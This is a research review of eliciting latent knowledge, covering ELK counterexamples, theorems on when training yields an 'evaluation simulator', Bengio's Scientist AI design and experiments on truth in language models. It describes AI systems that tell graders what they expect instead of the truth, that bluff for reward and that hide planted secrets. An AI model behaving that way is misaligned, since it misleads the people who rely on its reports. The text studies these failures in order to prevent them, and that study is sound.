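In the counterexample about late stages, a cautious robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. At that point the predictor can't yet predict whether he will steal it, but it can already predict that the owner will believe it is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save time by answering "safe" as soon as the predictor establishes either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will believe it is.

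Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the translator may give different answers about two situations that look the same on video, while the simulator would not. The counterexample is a simulator that picks at random among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers vary without reporting anything the predictor knows.

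These counterexamples show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but not how often any of them would fail. Christiano and colleagues call their objections to the penalties on computation and inconsistency far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Latent for whom?

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that contain decisions and utilities as well as ordinary variables. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides, and the utility is what training rewards.

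In the main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't mention sunshine, but the AI can make a good guess about it because sunshine affects the temperature. The developers see only the same reports. They can reward a correct answer about the temperature, but no arrow can run from sunshine to the utility, because they can't directly observe whether the sun shone.

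A variable counts as latent in this problem if it is latent for the person asking. The AI may observe it directly or may be better at inferring it. For example, a drone and its operator can both receive the same stream of laser measurements, but only the drone can turn them into the shapes of nearby objects.

In symbols, an honest answer D = y to a question about Y satisfies, for every other value ŷ,

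P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations)

where P_A is the probability under the agent's own model of the world. Developers can't usually read P_A, so they can't reward honesty directly. Rewarding truth would do instead if they could always recognise it. A referee who earns a bonus for every call that an infallible video review confirms does best by saying what he believes.

The example of the two referees illustrated Theorem 4.1, which states that a capable enough agent with enough information is truthful whenever it is honest. The proof uses a result by Richens and Everitt, which implies that the error in an agent's model shrinks as the agent gets closer to optimal behaviour in all conditions. A perfect model would give the true value a probability of 1, so once the error is below one half, the true value is the agent's best guess.

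Prelec's truth serum also rewards honesty about things nobody can check, but it gives a reward for each answer. Friedl and colleagues want training to produce an agent that stays honest after the rewards stop.

### The code that fools the engineer

In their code-checking example, an AI labels pieces of code as correct or buggy, and an engineer grades the labels. Suppose, to use made-up counts, that the engineer judges all 1,000 training snippets correctly, but 100 later snippets contain bugs too subtle for him to see.

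| Snippets | Number | Engineer's verdict | Honest, capable AI | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training, correct | 600 | correct | correct | correct |
| training, obvious bug | 400 | buggy | buggy | buggy |
| later, subtle bug | 100 | correct | buggy | correct |

Both AIs score 1,000 out of 1,000 in training. On the later snippets, the honest AI is always right and the simulator is always wrong. If the engineer graded those answers, he would give the honest AI 0 and the simulator 100, so further training on his grades would penalize the honest AI for its correct answers.

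The simulator is a case of goal misgeneralisation. Friedl and colleagues use this term for an agent that does as well as possible on its objective in training but, in new conditions, competently pursues a different objective and does very badly on the original one. The simulator detects subtle bugs well enough to predict that the engineer will miss them, so its failure comes from its goal rather than a lack of ability.

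Theorem 5.1 covers an engineer who makes mistakes during training. The AI earns 1 if its answer matches his verdict, E, and 0 otherwise. His mistakes are learnable if, for some training question, the verdict he will most probably give differs from the most probable truth, given what the AI can see. Adding ten subtly buggy snippets to the training set makes his mistakes learnable. The honest AI now scores 1,000 out of 1,010 and the simulator scores 1,010. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that is optimal for this reward is dishonest and is the evaluation simulator. If the agent is optimal only in the training conditions, the proof establishes how it answers only in those conditions.

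Random mistakes do less damage. If the engineer misclicks on 1% of snippets, nobody can predict which ones, so the true answer is still the best guess about his verdict.

Theorem 5.2 covers an engineer who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If training is "indifferent" between agents that are optimal in the training conditions, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any of them, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty but gives no probability of failure.

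The assumption that training may produce any agent with a perfect score already contains much of the conclusion, since it only remains to show that the simulator has such a score. The same argument would work for an AI that answers honestly except about a programming language missing from the training set. The simulator is a greater worry because the engineer's judgement produced the labels, and even a few learnable mistakes in them would give the simulator a higher score than an honest AI.

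Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 hold for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer doesn't affect anything else that its reward depends on. They therefore don't cover an AI that persuades the engineer to reach a wrong verdict.

### What could break the tie

In practice, training may favour truthful answers, because neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first and telling the truth may be simpler than modelling an engineer's blind spots. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence for this from Burns and colleagues, who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of their teachers' errors but copied others. These corrections are consistent with Theorem 5.1, because the models did not match the labels optimally. But the tendency to correct errors is not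 much of a safeguard, because it weakens as models fit their training labels better.

Harris and colleagues try to use the model's tendency to report its evaluator's view instead of preventing it. During training they tell the model how good its evaluator is, and afterwards they tell it that the evaluator is ideal. In one test, a model judged whether a user had added two single-digit numbers correctly. Pointing out a wrong sum always earned 1 point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, which the prompt stated. When the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, a case that did not appear in training, the model agreed with wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions of the evaluator's suggestibility.

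The improvement came from six of the nine training runs. In the other three, the model kept agreeing with the user. In a second test, on political even-handedness, the method raised the score from 49.8% to 64.8% after training on biased articles, but the original model scored 82.0% before any of this training. Both tests were small and used questions whose answers the researchers knew. The method also produces a simulator, though of an evaluator who is never fooled. Its answers are true only if the model correctly predicts what such an evaluator would say on questions that fool real people.

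Feedback on the model's internal workings avoids Theorem 5.2 more directly, because the theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour. The penalties proposed by Christiano and colleagues are feedback of this kind, as would be a reward based on unsupervised probes, which look for a truth signal in a model's activations without labelled examples. Removing the system's agency does not avoid the theorem. Friedl and colleagues say their results apply equally to Bengio's Scientist AI, which would learn the hidden truths behind recorded claims.

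### When the system's concepts are not ours

The theorems also assume that the developers and the AI use the same variables and agree on what each question refers to. An AI with no variable for Y would have no P_A(Y) to report, so the definition of honesty would not apply. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be in that case.

Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for matching the owner's concepts with the predictor's. In an easy case, the owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. A translator can search the points for a diamond and report which of the owner's three options fits. If the predictor represents only atoms or fields, the translator needs extra steps, which make it longer. The simulator stays the same length because it never uses the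 predictor's concepts, so a penalty on complexity could favour the simulator.

A predictor might also leave out the level of description that people care about. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that forecasts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. They worry most that a predictor's concepts will differ from people's in a way too messy to describe as a higher or lower level of abstraction. Large neural networks already contain a good deal of structure that researchers don't recognise, along with some that they do.

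"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" expresses hope that people could recognise the right translation if they saw it. If people were given the program for a simulation of our universe and the video it produces, they might find the part of the program that corresponds to a chair long before they could have discovered the program's laws themselves. But the builder would need to explain how people could tell a correct match from one that only produces believable answers, as the human simulator is designed to do.

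### Models that know more than they report

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models in a setting much like the code example. The model either calls a program correct or calls it buggy and supplies an input on which it fails. The reward pays b for any verdict of "correct", without checking it, and r for an input that really does expose a bug. On a buggy program, saying "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model's inputs work with probability p, the honest answer earns p · r on average, so honesty should survive when

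p · r / b > 1

One code model started with p = 0.735, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b. Across two code models, a logic task and school mathematics, no run that started above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Some runs that started slightly below it also avoided this outcome, because training improved the model's evidence before bluffing became dominant. Rewarding honesty too much caused the opposite error. When p · r was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

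In one version of the logic task, a linear probe fitted before the training could still read the truth from the activations of models that had collapsed into bluffing. The models had stopped reporting the truth because bluffing earned more reward. Rewarding evidence can prevent this only where the evaluator can check the evidence. An AI that used physics nobody else understood to tell that the diamond was a fake might have no evidence the owner could check.

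Other researchers plant the hidden knowledge themselves, so that they know what an elicitation method should find. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A second language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. In every setting, the best techniques relied on writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Their success may depend on how these models learned to keep secrets, and may not extend to secrets in general. A model trained to deny something when asked directly may have learned little about what to do with a reply already under way.

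*How to train your model organism* (2026) raises a related doubt about models with planted behaviour, which researchers call model organisms. Such a model is a good test only if it remains as capable as the model it came from and, apart from the planted behaviour, acts like an ordinary model. Earlier projects consistently measured whether the planted behaviour appeared, but seldom checked capability or other behaviour. According to the paper, Cywiński and colleagues partly checked whether the internal activations of their models with secrets still looked natural, but did not check general conversational ability. If planting a secret damages a model, a method may detect the damage rather than the secret, and so miss a secret that arose in ordinary training.

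*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a method for training a model to admit whether its previous answer was true, in the hope that the honesty will spread to other questions. To separate truth from belief, the researchers chose hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. The honesty mostly failed to spread when they trained the model to make admissions that were factually correct but contradicted this apparent belief, and much of the effect returned when the admissions matched the belief instead of the facts. So factually correct labels may not teach honesty on questions that the model gets wrong, and developers who want to label those questions by the model's beliefs must first find out what it believes.

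## Scientist AI, a proposal to train a model on the hidden truths behind recorded claims

An AI whose answers are graded can become an evaluation simulator, because it can get full marks by predicting how the grader will judge them. Under Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal, the model would have no grader and would learn by explaining a fixed collection of records, most of them about who claimed what and when. One explanation it would have to consider for each recorded claim is that the claim is true.

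### From imitating people to explaining them

An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would. Given the opening of a post on a flat-Earth forum, a good model produces more flat-Earth talk. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warned that an AI trained to imitate people could also pick up their instinct for self-preservation and their willingness to deceive. They proposed training an AI to explain human behaviour instead. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it to check the actions of AI agents they trust less.

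In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which appeared in June 2026 and was revised in July, Bengio's team works the idea out mathematically. Most of the team belong to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal. Their design has three stages: rewriting the data, training a model on it, and checking the model's answers before releasing them.

### Two kinds of record

The rewriting stage, called contextualization, turns every item of data into a statement that is certainly true. For example, it records a web page's claim that the Earth is flat as a communication act, meaning that a named source said something at a given time and place. This record is true even if the claim is false. The other kind of record is a factual observation, which must be a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. Factual observations use factual syntax, wording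 reserved for statements about the world itself.

| Raw item | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| a thermometer reading of 12°C | It was 12°C at this place and time. | factual observation |
| "The bridge is safe" on a company's website | The company's website claimed on this date that the bridge is safe. | communication act |
| "Hello!" | This person said "Hello!" | communication act |
| "Red is the best colour" | This person said that red is the best colour. | communication act |
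| a sentence on a web page telling an AI to ignore its instructions | The page contained this sentence. | communication act |

When in doubt, the rule is to record a statement as a communication act. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio puts the claims in scientific papers in the same category as tweets. The rule also lets the team avoid some philosophical disputes, because people who disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true will still agree that somebody said it.

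The border between the two kinds is less clear than the table suggests. Bengio's team give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact in factual syntax, but it is not a direct measurement, and elsewhere they treat published scientific theories as communication acts. Someone has to settle such cases for an entire training set, and the team describe what contextualization must achieve but do not give an algorithm for it.

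### The Predictor and the Explainer

Training starts from a prior P₀ over causal models of the world, for example one that favours models with short descriptions. Conditioning the prior on the dataset D_n, which contains n records, gives the posterior

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement and x is the context, both in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so a neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate it. Bengio's team require a training objective that reaches zero only if the Predictor's answer Q(y | x) equals P_n(y | x) for every question. They also forbid any training signal that depends on how the Predictor's answers affect the world, so that training never rewards it for slanting its answers.

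A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes that might account for a record. The Predictor estimates how probable each combination of causes z is, and how probable the record would be given that combination. Averaging over the combinations gives

Q(record) ≈ Σ_z Q(z) · Q(record | z)

Under Requirement 4.6 of the design, when a record describes somebody claiming X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the causes. It can add other causes that might help, such as the speaker's intentions or membership of a group.

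For a record that a company called a bridge safe, the Explainer would have to propose the cause "the bridge is safe" and might add "the company wants to sell something". Each could be true or false, which gives the same four cases as the earlier bridge example. The probabilities were known in that example, but here the Predictor would have to learn them from the records, along with what the names of the causes mean.

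The requirement exists because factual observations are scarce outside science and mathematics. In politics or business, nearly all the data consists of what people said, so the Predictor would otherwise get little practice in using factual syntax there. The requirement lets it get some practice from every recorded claim, because a better estimate of whether X is true can make the record easier to predict. But the requirement only puts "X is true" on the list of causes, and does not ensure that the Predictor gives this cause any influence or that "X is true" keeps its usual meaning.

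### Asking what is true and whom to trust

After training, the wording of a question determines what kind of answer the model gives. Asked whether a forum member would write that the Earth is flat, it predicts human behaviour, much as an ordinary language model does. When the statement "The Earth is flat" is given in factual syntax, the model estimates the probability that it is true. Bengio describes this second kind of question as a way to find out what the AI really thinks, as opposed to what a human would say.

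The same system could help a listener decide how far to trust a source. The useful quantity is how much more likely the source is to make a claim when it is true:

Q(source claims X | X is true) / Q(source claims X | X is false)

In the bridge example, this ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 for a speaker who wants to inform and 0.98 / 0.98 = 1 for a seller, so the seller's claim provides no evidence. A listener could also ask how likely the source is to have something to sell. The design includes practice on interventions, so the listener might even ask what the source would say if it had nothing to sell.

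An AI agent's claim that its proposed action is harmless is one more communication act. The design's guardrail would ignore that claim and query the Predictor, in factual syntax, for the probability of a specified harm with and without the action. It would block the action if taking it would raise the log-odds of harm, defined as log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, by more than a set threshold. People would have to choose the harm and the threshold.

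### A hundred posts and twenty measurements

A made-up example shows how the design should handle a false claim that many people repeat. Suppose a hundred posts claim that the Earth is flat. If the Earth is flat, people post this because they have noticed. If it is round, the posts need another cause, such as a group with a shared false belief, which has a prior probability of 0.01. The two explanations make the posts equally likely, and a flat and a round Earth start out equally probable. With no other data, the odds of a flat Earth against a round one are

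0.5 : (0.5 × 0.01) = 100 : 1

The number of posts makes no difference, since one shared belief would produce a hundred posts as easily as one.

Now add twenty measurements as factual observations, such as the distances at which ships disappear below the horizon. Each result has a probability of 0.001 if the Earth is flat and 0.99 if it is round, so each multiplies the odds of a round Earth by 990. After all twenty, those odds are

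990²⁰ / 100 ≈ 8 × 10⁵⁷

to 1. The evidence for a round Earth now wins by about 58 orders of magnitude, although the first measurement would have been enough to reverse the verdict, at 9.9 to 1.

The measurements also raise the probability that the people who wrote the posts share a false belief from about 0.01 to almost 1, because a flat Earth can no longer explain what they wrote. A good Predictor would therefore be nearly certain both that the Earth isn't flat and that members of the group will keep posting that it is.

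The figure of 58 orders of magnitude depends on the measurements being independent. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a shared fault, such as a badly designed instrument or an error in contextualization, would make a flat Earth look round in all twenty measurements. The odds of a round Earth then fall to 10,000 to 1, and further measurements with the same instrument would not raise them.

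The result also depends on the measurements being entered in the dataset as factual observations. If they are entered only as scientists' reports, a false belief shared by the scientists could explain them. If that shared false belief also has a prior probability of 0.01, the odds are even, because a flat Earth requires the scientists to be mistaken and a round Earth requires the forum members to be.

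| Evidence | Odds | Probability of a flat Earth |
|---|---|---|
| a hundred posts | 100 to 1 for flat | 0.99 |
| the posts and one measurement | 9.9 to 1 for round | 0.09 |
| the posts and twenty independent measurements | 8 × 10⁵⁷ to 1 for round | about 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| the posts and twenty measurements that may share a fault | 10,000 to 1 for round | 0.0001 |
| the posts and twenty reports of measurements | even | 0.50 |

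Real reports of a round Earth come from pilots, sailors, surveyors and others who are very unlikely to share one false belief. Still, the example shows that the design depends on the factual observations. Without any, the Predictor would have the same problem as with the bridge inspectors, whose reports fitted two opposite readings equally well.

### When opinions explain more than facts

Bengio's team assume that, given enough data, causal models in which latent facts play a central role will dominate the posterior. They argue that states of the world generally cause people's beliefs, which in turn cause what people say. A single fact, such as a chemical compound having a certain property, can explain statements by many people in many contexts. Facts also constrain each other in ways that claims do not, since two people can make contradictory claims but those claims can't both be true.

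This argument is persuasive when speakers have looked at the facts for themselves, but weaker when they mostly repeat each other. Suppose a thousand posts accuse a politician of taking a bribe, and all derive from one post whose writer is three times as likely to make the accusation if it is true than if it is false. Together, the posts should multiply the odds of a bribe by 3. A model that treated them as independent reports would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷. To avoid this error, the Predictor has to learn who copied whom. Once it accounts for the copying, the truth about the bribe explains very little of the data.

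Such cases don't contradict the assumption, which covers only typical cases and allows for other causes. But the records give the Predictor little training in judging truth in these cases, and people may particularly need its judgement there. Bengio's team say researchers should test the assumption in any system they build, for instance by inspecting the causes the Explainer proposes.

### What "X is true" might come to mean

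A more serious difficulty is that the Predictor might use "X is true" to represent something other than the truth of X, such as "informed people would say X". The Predictor would then be a human simulator that answers in factual syntax. Informed opinion would help to explain recorded claims at least as well as the truth does, since people act on what they believe.

Bengio's team reply with an argument they call semantic anchoring. They expect a latent fact to get its meaning from everything it has to fit, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, and statements that imply or contradict it. For example, "the bridge is safe" has to match its French translation, conflict with "the bridge will collapse under a lorry" and fit the results of load tests. A wrong meaning may fit some of these records, but the team doubt it would fit them all.

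Informed opinion fits nearly all of them, however.

| Evidence | If "X is true" means X is so | If it means informed people would say X |
|---|---|---|
| a sentence and its translation | agree | agree |
| a sentence and its negation | conflict | conflict |
| an engineer's report | fits, through the engineer's belief | fits |
| a failed load test on a bridge that every inspector had called safe | fits | fits only if the informed people have seen the result |
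| a flaw that no existing test reveals | "unsafe" | "safe" |

The failed load test is useful because it rules out the opinion people held before the test, but it does not rule out the opinion of people who know every result in the dataset. Those people would accept every factual observation, so the two meanings agree on all the records and differ only over the hidden flaw, which nobody has recorded.

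The team also argues from compression. The words that name a latent fact are the same words people use to claim it, so giving them one meaning in both uses should produce the shortest description of the data. Giving them a different meaning in each use would lengthen the description, and would have to predict the records better to make up for the extra length. If each extra bit of description halves the prior probability, a meaning that takes 20 more bits starts out about a million times less likely. That difference would decide between two meanings that fit the data equally well.

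The argument works only if the truth is the meaning of "X is true" that takes the fewest bits to describe, which nobody has shown. To predict what people write, the Predictor must already represent what informed people believe, so linking "X is true" to that belief may take very few bits. Linking it to the Predictor's own model of the world could take more, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried that the number of bits would grow as the model became more sophisticated. If informed opinion took 20 fewer bits than the truth, compression would favour it by about a million to one.

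When an audience member asked which part of the research programme was likely to be hardest, Bengio chose this one. He said he had arguments that the meanings of the latent variables should not drift, but he could not completely rule drift out. He suggested checking that the meanings match those an ordinary language model would give. That would catch gross errors, but an ordinary model learns its meanings from human text and could have the same fault. *Safety from Honesty* proposes testing pairs of questions that differ only in syntax, along with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. A Predictor that reported informed opinion could also pass these tests, as long as it distinguished informed opinion from what a particular person would say.

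When the meaning stays unclear, the team's fallback is for the Predictor to keep the intended meaning as a possibility unless the data rule it out, and to express any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty. Suppose the Predictor is asked whether a bridge with a hidden flaw is safe, and it gives equal weight to both meanings. The probability that the bridge is safe is 0.10, and the probability that informed people would call it safe is 0.98. The Predictor would answer with the average, 0.54, and a cautious user would stay off the bridge. This protection disappears if the Predictor has already learned the wrong meaning in training.

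### Intentions that nobody can observe

The speaker's intentions raise a different problem, because no factual observation can record them. *Safety from Honesty* classes agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the Predictor can only estimate how probable they are. Their probability is still a matter of fact. In the original bridge example, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.41 that somebody who says "safe" is selling. The statement "the probability that he is selling is between 0.35 and 0.45" is therefore true, whether or not he is selling. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.02, any answer between 0.37 and 0.43 is enough to establish this.

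The figure of 0.41 depends on the assumed shares of sellers and safe bridges, and other assumptions would give a different but equally exact figure. The choice of assumptions matters a great deal when inferring goals in general. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations can't distinguish an agent's goals from their opposites, and Bengio's team give a preference for short descriptions as the example for their prior. The Predictor might learn the missing assumptions from text, which is full of people explaining each other's motives. But these explanations are communication acts too, so it would have to work out how far to believe them.

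### How far to trust a confident answer

In his talk, Bengio describes a system that would sort statements into true, false and unknown. He argues that its answers of "true" and "false" can be trusted, given enough data and computation. It might still answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth, and he does not claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He considers the trustworthy answers sufficient for safety, because people can refrain from any action that the system does not confidently call safe.

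*Safety from Honesty* makes the claim precise. With the tolerance set at 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or makes the corresponding mistake near zero. Every such failure is an error of more than 0.05. The team assume that training makes errors of any given size vanishingly rare, so these failures become vanishingly rare too. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on this assumption. The assumption covers only typical questions, so an unusual one could still get an overconfident answer.

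An answer can match the posterior and still be wrong. A perfect Predictor that had seen only the hundred flat-Earth posts would give a probability of 0.99 that the Earth is flat. Bengio's team accept that the posterior can be wrong when data are lacking or the prior is bad, so they define an honest Predictor as one that approximates the posterior without regard to the effects of its answers.

The asymmetry also depends on the meaning of "true". In Bengio's worst case, the system confirms only what humans would say can be deduced, which makes it less useful but not misleading. The human simulator is worse because it says the robber's fake diamond is real. If "X is true" came to mean "informed people would say X", some of the Predictor's confident answers would be false in the cases where people most needed its help.

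### Whether the impossibility result applies

Friedl and colleagues say that their impossibility results cover Scientist AI, but they cite the 2025 proposal rather than the 2026 design, even though Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both their paper and *Safety from Honesty*. The theorem that rules out a guarantee of honesty assumes that an evaluator's verdicts determine the reward and that training does not favor one system over another when their scores are equally good.

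The 2026 design does not fit these assumptions as stated. Nobody grades the Predictor's answers, and its objective must have only one minimum, which determines its answers about latent facts as well as recorded ones. A Predictor that matched the posterior on every record but reported informed opinion about hidden flaws would not reach that minimum. If LawZero can build such an objective and train a model close enough to the minimum, the theorem does not apply. The team has set the single minimum as a requirement but has not yet demonstrated a system that meets it.

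Contextualization could also reintroduce an evaluator. Suppose a program accepts 1,000 statements as proven, and ten of them rest on the same subtle error. "The program would accept X" then predicts these records best, just as the engineer's verdict best predicted his own labels. Bengio's team assume that only true statements enter the data as factual observations, and recommend caution about occasional errors. They could instead treat the program as another fallible source and record only that it accepted X. But doing this for every factual observation would leave only communication acts in the dataset, and the flat-Earth example would return to even odds.

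The theorem assumes a shared understanding of each question, so it doesn't address whether the meaning of "X is true" would drift. That possible drift is the design's weakest point. Bengio's team say they have only partly mitigated the elicitation problem, and that a Predictor may hold beliefs it cannot express in words. The two papers disagree less than the claim about Scientist AI suggests. The design replaces an evaluator's judgement with a prior, a set of factual observations and an assumption about language, and any guarantee of honesty would have to come from those.

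The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* concerns another danger, that training might happen to produce a Predictor whose mistakes combine to cause some specified harm. It bounds the probability of this by C_bad × R_shell. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and C_bad is the greatest factor by which training could raise that share. To show why R_shell might be tiny, the paper gives the example of a chatbot that can harm a hundred users only if the Predictor misjudges 10,000 of its replies. If one Predictor in a hundred makes each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes them all. The number is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single misunderstanding of the word "harm" could produce thousands of these mistakes at once. Nobody can directly compute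 C_bad or R_shell in practice.

### What researchers have tested

*Safety from Honesty* contains no experiments, and as of early October 2026 LawZero does not appear to have published tests of a trained Predictor. The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over the hidden causes that the Explainer proposes, and a well-trained Predictor should give the same answer both ways. In an independent study, *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven frontier language models already show this consistency.

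In one type of question, a model saw reports about a claim from sources with known track records. It estimated the probability of the claim, the probability that one of the sources was careful, and the probability of the claim if that source was careful or careless. Each estimate came from a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one to fit another. Suppose a model says that the source is careful with probability 0.7, and that the claim has a probability of 0.9 if so and 0.5 if not. Its direct answer should then be

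0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

If it says 0.85 instead, it is inconsistent by 7 percentage points, or 0.47 in log-odds.

The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The hardest questions described the evidence in words such as "usually" and asked about a claim made up of several linked parts. On these, the average gap in log-odds was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from instability, which averaging several answers would reduce, while Gemini's inconsistency persisted across wordings.

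Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, so a gap is a useful warning of error even when nobody knows the right answer, but it does not show which answer to believe. Where Gemini was clearly inconsistent, the average over hidden causes was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. Going through hidden causes, as the Explainer would, therefore does not reliably improve the answers of models without Scientist AI training.

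Potash's test can't show what a model means by "true", because informed opinion obeys the laws of probability just as the truth does. Finding out would take questions that informed people get wrong and a model trained on contextualized records. Bengio's team want the Predictor to learn only from contextualized data, so they don't want to build it from an existing language model. But they suggest fine-tuning one on such data as an experiment, which would take far fewer resources and would test whether factual syntax changes what a model reports.

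## Whether language models learn to separate what is said from what is true

Ordinary language models also learn from text in which people contradict each other, usually without labels showing who is right. Studying these models can show how readily a network learns to represent speakers and to represent truth, and whether labels help, even though they were not built to Bengio's design.

### Inferring who wrote a text

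Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can't predict text well without inferring something about the author. Training data contains only the author's words, not the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them. But to continue an essay arguing that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to guess what else such an author would believe.

Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, and a third believe another set, B. The remaining third believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network on them without labeling the articles by author. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% could have come from an A author, 33% from a B author, and 36% only from an author who believes everything.

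The network had also learned to recognise the type of author. A simple classifier identified it with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. This is close to the best possible accuracy if each statement is one token and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything will draw the first five statements from the same set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, and will then look like an A or a B author. Since a third of the authors are of this type, an ideal observer would be wrong 1/3 × 1/16, or about 2%, of the time.

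The network had no way to learn whether A or B is correct, because nothing in the encyclopedia indicates which is. Andreas adds that we shouldn't expect a model trained on authors who contradict each other to have its own belief about any statement, since the beliefs belong to the authors it imitates. The same limit applies to an example he takes from Radford and colleagues, who trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews. One neuron came to indicate whether a review was favourable, and it predicted ratings with 92% accuracy. The neuron represents a latent variable, the reviewer's attitude, which can be negative even when the product is good.

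### Grouping the truthful authors together

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model could learn to predict whether a statement is true by modeling the kind of author who would write it. No author is right about everything, but authors who are right about one subject may tend to be right about others and to write in similar ways. A model could group these authors into a truthful "persona" and expect true statements in text written in that style.

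Researchers tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They fine-tuned Alpaca, a small chat model from 2023, on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Since the questions are unrelated, knowing one answer shouldn't help with another.

| Training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
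|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| true answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| false answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |

Training had a general effect, but the model may have learned to be sceptical rather than truthful. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On the second set of misconceptions, the gain from training on true answers was only 5 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The fall after training on false answers was much clearer.

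For a cleaner test, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on equations written by several artificial agents. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, such as addition and subtraction. When some agents were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one, the network predicted that an agent that had been right about three operators would also be right about a fourth, without any examples of that agent using it. When each training agent was right about a different pair of operators, the network predicted that the most truthful new agent would get the fourth operator wrong, because the training agent most similar to that new agent got it wrong. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, similarly found that a one-layer model learned to separate true from false statements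 when true statements appeared together.

Grouping agents in this way doesn't identify which group is truthful. Joshi and colleagues chose the "correct" meaning of each operator at random, so swapping "correct" and "incorrect" throughout would describe the network's two groups equally well. The bridge inspectors' labels could be swapped in the same way. For Alpaca, the researchers supplied the information that identifies the truthful group when they chose which answers to train on.

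### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems

A model trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem, with no authors named, might still favour the correct ones because they follow a rule. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training networks from scratch on mathematics. The main models had 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and later ones had up to 3.08 billion.

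One corpus contained 5,000 problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. A second gave each problem only one solution, which was correct half the time. The errors were either random or coherent. A random error was a plausible slip, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 when the answer is 2x + 15. A coherent error came from a false rule applied every time, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

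The obvious measure is to show the model a correct and an incorrect solution and see which it considers more probable. With random errors, this is misleading. Suppose a model has no preference and simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50. If there are ten possible wrong answers, it gives each of them 0.05, and the correct answer wins every comparison. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with all the possible wrong answers together:

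share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong answer) over all possible wrong answers)

A model that reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure. The 86-million-parameter model trained on the first corpus with random errors scores very differently depending on the measure used.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
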